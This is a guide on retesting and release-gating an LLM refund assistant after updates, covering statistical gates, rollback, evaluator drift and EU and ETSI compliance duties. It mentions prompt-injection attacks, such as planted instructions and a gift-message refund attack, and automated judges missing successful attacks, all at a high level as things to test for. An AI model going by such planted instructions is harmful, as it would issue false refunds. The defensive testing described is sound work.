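Using too many statistical gates causes false alarms. If a company runs 20 independent tests on a harmless update, and each has a 5% chance of blocking it, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Engineers who see frequent false alarms may start to ignore the gates. The company can use fewer groups, or require a second run on new cases before a borderline result blocks the release.

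The engineers should also test the gates by deliberately breaking the product. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) describes a trial with two sets of support tickets, in which the researchers removed key safety constraints from a prompt. The share of replies that obeyed the policy fell by 97 points in one set and 93 in the other, and the gates blocked both versions. Almost any test would detect a change that large. A subtler edit that biased how the system routed tickets lowered the share by only eight and two percentage points, and the gates still blocked it. With 60 tickets per set, two points is about one ticket, so gates that strict would probably block some harmless updates too.

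The retailer could check the gates by deleting the refund rules in one test copy and slightly weakening a single rule in another. If the gates stop only the first copy, they need more test cases or a tighter margin.

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), a case study of an application made of several AI agents, recommends checking how the system works as well as what it writes. The most useful signal of severe problems was how well evidence supported the answers. For the retailer, a gate could check whether the model received the refund rules before it requested a refund. This would catch a broken document search even if the model guessed the right answer.

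### Releasing in stages, with a way back

An update that passes the gates may still fail with real customers. The engineers can first run it in shadow mode, in which the new version receives copies of real messages but customers see only the old version's replies. The new version's refund tool records requests without paying any refunds. Zhou recommends shadow mode for high-risk uses, followed by a limited release with stopping rules set in advance.

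The retailer might then send 5% of conversations to the new version for three days, 25% for a week, and finally all of them. It could return to the old version if staff confirm one false refund that the old version would have rejected, or if refund requests rise by more than a fifth. With 2,000 conversations a day, the first stage covers only about 300. None of these may involve an attacker, so three days without a problem are weak evidence that the new version is secure. A small first stage mainly helps by limiting the damage if something goes wrong.

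Engineers need every part of the old version to return to it, so they should save each release as a set that includes the model's exact name, the system prompt, the application code, the filters, the tool descriptions, the settings and a copy of the search index. If they restore only the old model and keep a prompt written for the new one, they create a combination that nobody has tested.

Some updates can't be safely reversed. Engineers can't return to a model that its provider has retired, and returning to LiteLLM 1.83.7 would bring back the flaw that let strangers use invented access tokens. Engineers then need another fallback, such as switching off the assistant's refunds and sending refund requests to staff. Returning to the old version also doesn't undo refunds already paid or remove malicious notes from the assistant's memory.

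### How a bad update can pass

**An average pass rate can hide a critical failure.** A new version may pass more cases overall and still let any customer read another's address. Setting a separate pass threshold for each group of cases prevents this only if the serious cases have their own group. In a group of 200 customer-data cases with a 99% threshold, a version that failed only the address case would still pass.

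**The evaluator may change with the model.** If the retailer's judge is a model from the same provider, called by a name that the provider can point to a newer version, an update may change the assistant and the judge at once. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time before and after the update, but the old judge detects 90% of the successes and the new one only 70%. Ignoring false alarms, the measured rate falls from 9% to 7%, although the assistant is no more secure. The engineers should pin the judge to a fixed version, separately from the assistant. When they have to replace it, they should use the new judge to relabel the old assistant's saved replies before comparing the two versions of the assistant.

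A change of testing tool can have the same effect. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation service to shut down on 30 November 2026 and recommended moving to Promptfoo. Customers who moved their tests should check that the new evaluators give the saved replies the same labels as the old ones did.

A regression suite that never changes suffers from dataset rot, as published attack lists do, and the engineers will also have tuned their filters to it. One way to check whether the suite is out of date is to count how many of the attacks discovered in the last three months resemble a case already in it. If few do, a perfect score mostly shows that the software resists older attacks. The old cases should stay, since a past failure can return, but the suite also needs newer ones.

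**Someone chooses the threshold after seeing the result.** A team about to launch may decide that a 1.4-point rise is close enough to a one-point limit. Repeating a failed test until it passes is a less obvious version of the same mistake. If a bad update has a 20% chance of passing each run, it has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three. Engineers should record every run and repeat one only for a reason set in advance, such as a network failure. If a manager overrides a gate, the record should include the manager's name and reason. Zhou recommends separating the people who build a product from those who review its tests, which makes it harder to approve such exceptions quietly.

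### Full or selective retesting

According to NASA, retesting an entire complex system after every change can cost too much. Its handbook describes several ways to select tests. The most cautious is to run every test that could give a different result after the change. In ordinary code, engineers can often find these tests by tracing which parts of the program use the changed lines. With a new model, this approach means running every test that involves the model, because nobody can trace which replies will change.

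Engineers who run only some of the regression tests can miss many new failures. If an update causes five new failures among 500 cases and the engineers run a random 50, they have about a 59% chance of missing all five. Choosing the riskiest cases lowers that chance only if the engineers guess correctly where the update did harm.

The cost of full retesting varies widely. Bhardwaj estimates that an agent needs about 100 runs per scenario to detect a ten-point drop in its success rate. A suite of 50 scenarios would take 5,000 runs, which at $5 to $15 each would cost $25,000 to $75,000 per update. But Bhardwaj's own experiments cost $227 for 7,605 runs, or about three cents each. The retailer's assistant handles short conversations, so each run probably costs closer to three cents. At that price, the full scan of 6,000 requests would cost about $180.

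Staff time may cost more. If the evaluators flag 180 replies (3%) and a person spends two minutes on each, reading them takes six hours.

Sequential testing can reduce the number of runs, because the engineers check the evidence after every run and stop once it is strong enough. To decide between a failure rate of 2% and one of 4%, they start with a score of 1. Each failure doubles the score, because failures are twice as likely at 4%. Each pass multiplies it by 0.96 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.98. They block the update if the score reaches 16 and accept it if the score falls to 0.21. These limits give about a 5% chance of blocking a version that fails 2% of the time, and a 20% chance of accepting one that fails 4% of the time.

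With no failures, the engineers could stop after 76 runs. If the true rate is 2%, they would need about 210 on average, compared with about 390 for a test of fixed size with the same error rates. Both numbers are far below 1,140 because this test compares the new version with a fixed 2%, not with a second measured rate. The runs must also be independent, so the engineers should draw different cases in random order. Bhardwaj reports that sequential testing cut the number of runs by 78% in the experiments.

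Bhardwaj also compares behavioural fingerprints, which summarise features such as the tools an agent used and the structure of its output. In the experiments, this method had an 86% chance of detecting changes that pass/fail tests missed entirely. A changed fingerprint is a good reason to move from a partial test to a full one, though it isn't necessarily a security problem.

Zhou suggests matching the amount of testing to the size of the change. A new provider or a wider purpose for the product might require the full regression set and red teaming, while a small prompt edit might need only part of the set. The retailer should be stricter about prompts, since even a small edit can change which attacks work and a full run costs it relatively little:

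| Change | Tests to run before release |
|---|---|
| Any change | Direct tests of the refund tool, and the ten most serious past failures |
| New documents | Also the search test, and planted documents if a new group of people can write them |
| Application or tool code | Also every test that the claims table links to that code |
| System prompt, filter or tool description | Also the full frozen set |
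| Model or provider | Also the full frozen set and a fresh set, with a manual test for a new generation or provider |

Testing for each of the ten past failures 59 times takes 590 requests. Sent ten at a time, with five seconds per reply, they would take about five minutes and cost about $18, which is cheap enough to run them even after a change as small as rewording the greeting.

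## When an update makes earlier compliance evidence out of date

The retailer can now decide which tests to run before it releases an update, but it also has to decide how far its older test reports still apply, because other companies may be relying on them. Suppose its payment processor asks for proof that the assistant is secure, and the retailer sends its March test report even though the provider replaced the model in April. All the numbers in the report are correct for the assistant tested in March, but some no longer apply to the one customers use now.

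### What a test result is evidence of

A test result is evidence about the version and configuration that the engineers tested. After a change, the result supports a claim about the new version only if the change could not affect that claim.

The March report includes the claim that the refund tool never pays more than £100 per order without approval. The tool's code enforces this limit whatever the model requests, so replacing the model can't affect the claim, and the March result still holds in June. The report also includes the claim that planted instructions rarely cause a refund request. This depends on the model, so the March result no longer supports the claim, though it may still be true of the new model.

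The retailer needs evidence to say that a change could not affect a given claim. This evidence can be easy to gather for ordinary software, but not for a new model. After a gateway upgrade, for example, the engineers can send 100 saved requests through the old and new gateways and compare everything that reaches the model provider, including the settings. They can then pass 100 saved replies back through both. If nothing differs, the upgrade is very unlikely to have changed how the assistant responds to attacks, and the earlier results still apply.

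The March result is still some evidence about the April model, since a new model usually resembles the one it replaced, so the attacks that worked before are a good place to start retesting. But the confidence interval in the March report accounts only for chance in the March tests, not for differences between models. Franco's persuasion attack, for example, worked far more often on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5, so even a very precise measurement of Fable 5 would probably have been a poor guide to Fable 5.1.

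Evidence can also go out of date without any change to the product, when someone discovers a new flaw or attack, or when the engineers learn that their evaluator had been missing successful attacks.

### The cost of retesting

One objection to retesting everything after each update is that no company can afford it, and that trying would delay security patches. This is partly right, and how much a company should retest depends on what it is testing.

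The rule requires new tests only for the claims that a change could affect. The retailer's full automated scan costs only about $180 plus staff time, but manual tests are expensive, and the retailer can't arrange one for every update. For an agent that works on long tasks, even the automated tests may cost too much to repeat after every update.

A company in that position can update its model less often and enforce more of its rules in code, so that a new model can't affect them. If it still can't afford the tests, it can make a weaker but true statement, such as "We tested version 4.2 in March. Version 4.3 uses a newer model, and we have repeated only the refund tests."

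Security patches need different treatment. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw in the gateway, a week of full testing might find a fault in the patch, but it would leave customers exposed to a known attack in the meantime. The engineers should run the few minutes of tests that follow any change, install the patch, and then finish the other affected tests. Until those tests are finished, they should mark the affected evidence as provisional.

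Releasing security patches separately from new features helps because a small patch affects few claims, so engineers can test it quickly. If they bundle the patch with a new feature, they must either delay the patch or release the feature before testing it properly.

A more serious difficulty is that engineers will sometimes misjudge what a change can affect, as they did when the feature for returning presents brought back the gift-message attack. Suppose the retailer makes 40 updates a year and decides each time that five claims are unaffected. If each of those 200 decisions has a 2% chance of being wrong, the retailer can expect about four mistakes a year, and the chance of at least one is about 98% if the mistakes are independent. Running the full set of tests every three months, whatever has changed, limits how long such a mistake can last.

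### When the Cyber Resilience Act applies to the assistant

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software that connect to a device or network. The law firm Lewis Silkin points out that companies outside the EU, including British ones, must also comply if they sell there. The duty to report attacks began on 11 September 2026, and most other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

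On 27 July 2026, the European Commission published more than 80 pages of guidance on how it interprets the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA). The guidance isn't binding, but Jones Day expects national authorities to use it to interpret the rules consistently (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). According to *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, part of an unofficial guide at cyberresilienceact.eu, the wording is final but formal adoption is still waiting for translations.

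The Act leaves out much software that runs only on a company's own servers. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* cites the guidance's example that an app people install on their phones is a product under the Act, but a web application they use only through a browser is not, unless it supports the functions of such a product. The retailer's assistant is on its website, so the Act probably doesn't cover it.

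But if the retailer builds the assistant into a shopping app that customers install, the app is a product, and the retailer's server software for the assistant is probably part of it. The Act counts remote software as part of a product if the manufacturer designed it or had it designed, and the product could not perform one of its functions without it.

The hosted model is different because the retailer did not design it. The closest example comes from the European Commission's draft guidance of March 2026, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), in which a bank adds another company's customer-support chat to its app. The draft treats the chat as similar to a bought-in component. The bank must consider how an attacker could use the chat, keep it separate from the core banking functions, and check the supplier's security. By the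 same reasoning, the retailer would be responsible for assessing the risks that the model brings to its app.

A planted instruction works as well in a browser as in an app, so the exclusion is no evidence that the browser version is safer. The payment firm can also require test results by contract, regardless of what the Act covers. The rest of this discussion of the Act assumes that the retailer sells to EU customers through an app.

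### What the Act requires after an update

Annex I of the Act requires manufacturers to apply "effective and regular tests and reviews of the security of the product". They must do this, and handle vulnerabilities, throughout the support period, which lasts at least five years unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Providers can retire a hosted model with a few months' notice, so the retailer will probably replace its model several times in those five years.

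The final guidance has a new section on this duty. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), repeating unchanged tests at intervals is not enough. Manufacturers must also regularly review whether new threats or vulnerabilities require changes to their tests, and test more often where the risk is higher. A retailer that ran only its frozen set every week would probably fall short of this. The fresh set of attacks is better evidence that it keeps its tests up to date.

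An update is a substantial modification if it is made after the product goes on the market and either affects the product's compliance with the essential cybersecurity requirements or changes the intended purpose for which the manufacturer assessed it. The Act treats the modified product as new, so the manufacturer has to assess its conformity again. For most products, the manufacturer can do this itself.

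The size of the change doesn't decide the matter. What counts is whether it adds risks that the original risk assessment did not cover. The draft suggests asking whether an update:

- gives attackers a new way in, such as another interface or an outside service;
- makes a new kind of attack possible;
- makes a known attack more or less likely, for example by weakening a safeguard;
- changes how much harm a known attack could do.

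A yes to any of these means that the manufacturer should reassess the risks, but does not automatically make the update a substantial modification.

In the draft's examples, a small "remember me" feature counts as a substantial modification because it stores login tokens that a thief could steal, and the manufacturer had not considered that risk. Adding group chat to a messaging app does not count, because the manufacturer had already assessed group chat and prepared safeguards for it. A patch that fixes a faulty input check does not count either, because it only reduces risk.

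Addleshaw Goddard reports that, under the final guidance, even a security patch may be a substantial modification if it adds new or increased risks that the manufacturer had not foreseen, for example by changing where data goes or adding an interface that outsiders can reach. According to a recital of the Act that Springlex (2024) reproduces, whether a new feature arrives separately or with a security update makes no difference to whether it counts as a substantial modification.

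Even after a substantial modification, manufacturers need not repeat tests for aspects that the modification does not affect, according to an earlier EU guide to product law that the draft quotes. The burden of proof rightly falls on whoever makes the change, who must show that the old documents still apply. This is close to the rule for test results given above. A retailer that reuses its March results has to explain why the April change could not affect them.

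The manufacturer must keep its risk assessment and technical documentation accurate even when an update is not a substantial modification. The legal category of an update therefore doesn't determine whether old test results are still valid. A minor update can invalidate a result without requiring a new conformity assessment, and many results can remain valid after a major update.

Apart from the reporting duties, the Act applies to products that reach the market before 11 December 2027 only if they are substantially modified on or after that date. The March draft guidance would then have required the whole product to comply. The final version requires this only of the substantially modified part, according to *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* by the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group that had lobbied for the change. But the draft also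 expected manufacturers to be able to show, if an authority asked, that their later updates were not substantial modifications, which would be difficult for a retailer that keeps no record of its updates.

### Reporting attacks on time

Manufacturers must already report to the authorities when attackers exploit a vulnerability in their product or a severe incident affects its security. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other mitigation for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month of the 72-hour notification for an incident. These duties cover products already on the market and continue after the support period ends.

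A new CVE for the retailer's gateway does not by itself start the reporting deadline. Addleshaw Goddard explains that a manufacturer has to report a flaw in someone else's component only if attackers have exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. The retailer would not have to report its red-team findings, because its testers had permission to make those attacks. If customers began using the gift-message attack to get false refunds through the app, the retailer would probably have to report it.

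The deadlines run from when the manufacturer is reasonably certain, after a first assessment, that an attack has happened. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), when the EU's reporting website opened in September, it did not record that time, so manufacturers have to prove it from their own records. The retailer also needs to find out quickly which versions of its gateway, prompt and model were live during the attack. This takes minutes if it has kept an inventory for each release, but otherwise its engineers could spend much of the 24 hours on it.

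### "Should" and "shall" in the ETSI standard

ETSI's standard for AI security deals with updates more directly than the Act does. But its advice to treat a major update "as though a new version of a model has been developed" and test again, in provision 5.4.1-2, uses the word "should", which in ETSI's standards marks a recommendation. "Shall" marks a requirement. The difference affects several provisions on changes:

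| Event | What the standard calls for | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| A company plans to use a released model | Run evaluations of the model again | Shall |
| A company adds or changes a setting | Assess any new security risks | Shall |
| An operator plans to update a model | Tell users beforehand | Shall |
| A developer makes a major update to an AI system | Carry out new security tests | Should |
| A developer changes a system prompt | Keep a log of the change | Should |
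| A developer changes a model that others use | Help operators evaluate it, for example through early access | Should |

A company could therefore skip the new tests after a major update and still meet the standard's requirements on that point. A customer who reads "We conform to EN 304 223" in a sales document should ask which of the standard's recommendations the company follows.

Provision 5.2.3-3 closes part of this gap. It requires the retailer to run evaluations again on any released model it plans to use, including a newer model for its assistant. But the provision doesn't specify which evaluations to run or what results are acceptable. It is also hard to apply to a silent change, because the retailer cannot plan to use a model it does not know about. The retailer should therefore ask the provider for a contract term guaranteeing advance notice of model changes.

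Following the ETSI standard would not by itself prove compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act. If the EU formally recognises a standard, products that follow it are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, no standard had that status under the Act as of 27 July 2026.

### Approving changes in advance

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use. Its main security duty applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who can borrow money. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout their lives, including protection against poisoned training data and inputs designed to mislead the model. An assistant that answers questions and issues refunds is probably not high-risk, but a recruitment tool built on the same model could be.

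Under the AI Act's own definition, a change is a substantial modification only if the company did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after it goes on the market, changes that the company specified in advance and documented in the original assessment don't count.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment to the AI Act postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and lending, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery.

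Some products will fall under both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI system that meets that Act's essential requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity demonstrates this. Article 12 doesn't cover the AI Act's separate accuracy requirement. According to Orrick, the Commission has said it may publish further guidance on how the two laws fit together.

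US medical device regulation goes further in approving changes beforehand. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan when it asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, what results it will accept, and what risks the changes could bring. If the FDA authorises the device with the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

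Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours in scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the model on images from more hospitals, as long as the new version misses no more tumours on a fixed set of scans than the old one did. The company would still test every new version, but it wouldn't wait for the regulator to review each one. Extending the software to a different disease would be outside the plan.

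The retailer could write a similar plan for its model. The plan might allow a newer version from the same provider if it passes every release gate, and require a new risk assessment if the version has a new capability that affects the refund tool, such as GPT-6 Astra's ability to keep working while a tool is still running. The engineers can plan how to test a future model, but they can't foresee everything it will be able to do.

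Such a plan would also help under the Cyber Resilience Act, since an update is less likely to count as a substantial modification if the manufacturer has already assessed its risks. But the FDA reviews a medical-device plan before the manufacturer uses it, while most manufacturers under the Act can assess their own products, so a vague plan is more likely to go unchallenged. A sentence such as "The model may improve over time" should not count as planning, because it does not specify any risk, test or limit.

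### Four updates to the assistant

The retailer's engineers are considering four updates. They would upgrade the gateway from LiteLLM 1.83.7 to 1.84.0, move to a newer version of the hosted model, and add "Do whatever you can to keep unhappy customers" to the system prompt. They would also let the assistant send refunds to a bank account that the customer types into the chat, to help customers whose cards have expired.

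| Update | Results that may no longer hold | What to retest | Is a new conformity assessment likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway patch | Gateway scan and access tests | Version, invented keys and tokens, saved requests | No |
| New model version | Every result that depends on the model | Full frozen set and fresh attacks | Probably not, if it passes every gate |
| Edited prompt | Every result that depends on the model | Full frozen set | Probably not, unless it weakens a safeguard |
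| New refund power | Refund tests, and every result that depends on the model | New threat model, direct tool tests, frozen and fresh sets, manual test | Yes, unless the original assessment covered it |

The gateway patch stops strangers from using invented access tokens, so it reduces risk without changing the assistant's purpose. If the saved requests and replies pass through unchanged, the results for jailbreaks and planted documents still apply. The engineers should still read the release notes, because a version that also opened a new interface to outsiders would need a closer look.

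The retailer has to test a new model version before it can decide whether the update legally counts as a substantial modification, because it needs to know whether the update makes known attacks more likely to succeed. If planted instructions work no more often than before, the retailer has a good argument that the risk has not grown, but if they work three times as often, it would be hard to argue that the original risk assessment still holds.

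The answer may also depend on who makes the change. Under the March draft, a major change by an outside cloud provider should not count as a substantial modification, because the manufacturer is not responsible for that service. The manufacturer might still have to revise its own risk assessment. If that reasoning applies to hosted models, a provider could replace the retailer's model without triggering a new conformity assessment, even though most of the retailer's behavioural results would be out of date. This is less clear when the retailer chooses the new version itself. The retailer should ask a lawyer to check the final guidance on this point before relying on the draft.

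The edited prompt is the smallest update and the easiest to misjudge. The new sentence may weaken the prompt's refund rules, even though it adds no interface and connects no tool. If the original risk assessment listed those rules as a safeguard, the edit could affect the product's compliance. The results of the frozen set would show whether it did.

**New refund power.** Refunds currently go back to the card that paid for the order, so someone who steals a customer's login gains little by requesting one. With the new power, the thief could have the money sent to their own account. Even with the daily cap of £2,000, the loss could reach £14,000 in a week if nobody noticed. The change therefore allows a new kind of attack with a larger possible loss. It resembles the draft's example of a dashboard that only displayed data from machines and is then able to control them, which the draft treats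 as a substantial modification.

The retailer can keep some of its evidence even for the new refund power. The gateway has not changed, so the tests for invented keys and tokens are still valid. The hash of the search model's weights still matches, which shows that the model has not changed either.

### A sample evidence record

*The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), advice to manufacturers from the security company SCHUTZWERK, recommends attaching a "security delta assessment" to each release. The assessment contains the updated threat model, changed components, test results, approval decision and documentation changes. The retailer can also keep a separate evidence record for each security claim and use the assessment to list which records are still valid after a release and why.

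A record for the claim about customers' details might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | None of the tested prompts made the assistant reveal another customer's details |
| Product version | Assistant 4.3; LiteLLM 1.84.0; hashes of the application code, system prompt and search model |
| Hosted model | The provider's exact dated name; tested on 9 November 2026; no hash available |
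| Configuration | Model settings; filter version 6; permissions on the tool's account; copy of the search index from 8 November |
| Test set | Customer-data set, version 12, with its hash: 80 prompts, ten runs each |
| Evaluator | Search rule, version 5, which found 95 of 100 leaks in a labelled sample; a person read every flagged reply |
| Raw results | 800 attempts: 788 replies and 12 timeouts; six replies flagged, no leaks confirmed; location and hash of the file of replies |
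| Exceptions | Timed-out requests not repeated; prompts in English only |
| Sign-off | Names of the tester and of a reviewer from outside the team; date |
| Validity ends | See the conditions below |

The claim is narrower than "The assistant protects customers' data" because the tests can't support one that broad. None of the 80 wordings tested succeeded, but up to about 4% of similar wordings could still work. The tests also didn't cover customers who write in French, so the retailer can't use this record to answer a question from a French business partner.

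The hashes let a reviewer check whether the record describes the product in use. The reviewer can ask for a hash of the live system prompt and compare it with the one in the record. If they differ, the prompt has changed since the test, even if only by one character. The hosted model can't be checked this way, so the record gives its exact name and the test date instead.

The record should stop counting as current evidence for the claim when any of these happens:

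- the hosted model, system prompt, filters or tool descriptions change;
- the assistant gains access to more customer data, or to a new source of text;
- a scheduled test or a real incident reveals a leak;
- somebody publishes a new attack that might work on the assistant;
- the engineers find that the evaluator misses more leaks than they thought;
- three months pass.

The time limit is a matter of judgement, since nothing in particular happens on the last day. It is there to catch changes that nobody noticed. The retailer should keep expired records, because they may help to explain a later incident.

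### How to recognise weak evidence

A reviewer at the payment firm may have only an hour to read the retailer's evidence. Several problems are quick to find:

- **The version is missing or vague.** "Our AI assistant" could mean any release, and a model name that always points to the latest version could have meant a different model a week later.
- **The dates don't fit.** If the test took place in March and the current version came out in June, the retailer should explain why each result still applies.
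- **The configuration is different.** The tests may have covered the bare model, or a copy with a stricter filter than customers get.
- **There is a percentage but no counts.** "99% secure" could mean one success in 100 attempts or 100 in 10,000, and it leaves out what the retailer counted as a success.
- **The test set never changes.** A perfect score on the same prompts for two years may show only that the engineers have tuned the product to pass them.
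- **There are no exceptions.** A scan of thousands of requests nearly always has some timeouts, doubtful replies or untested features, so a spotless record suggests that someone left them out.
- **The builder is also the only reviewer.** The results may be accurate, but nobody with less to lose from a delay has checked them.

The reviewer should also ask for some of the raw replies, and choose them at random instead of letting the retailer pick them. If the evaluator mislabeled 10% of the replies, a random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one mislabeled reply. A retailer that can't produce the replies may have done the tests properly, but the reviewer can't check the labels.
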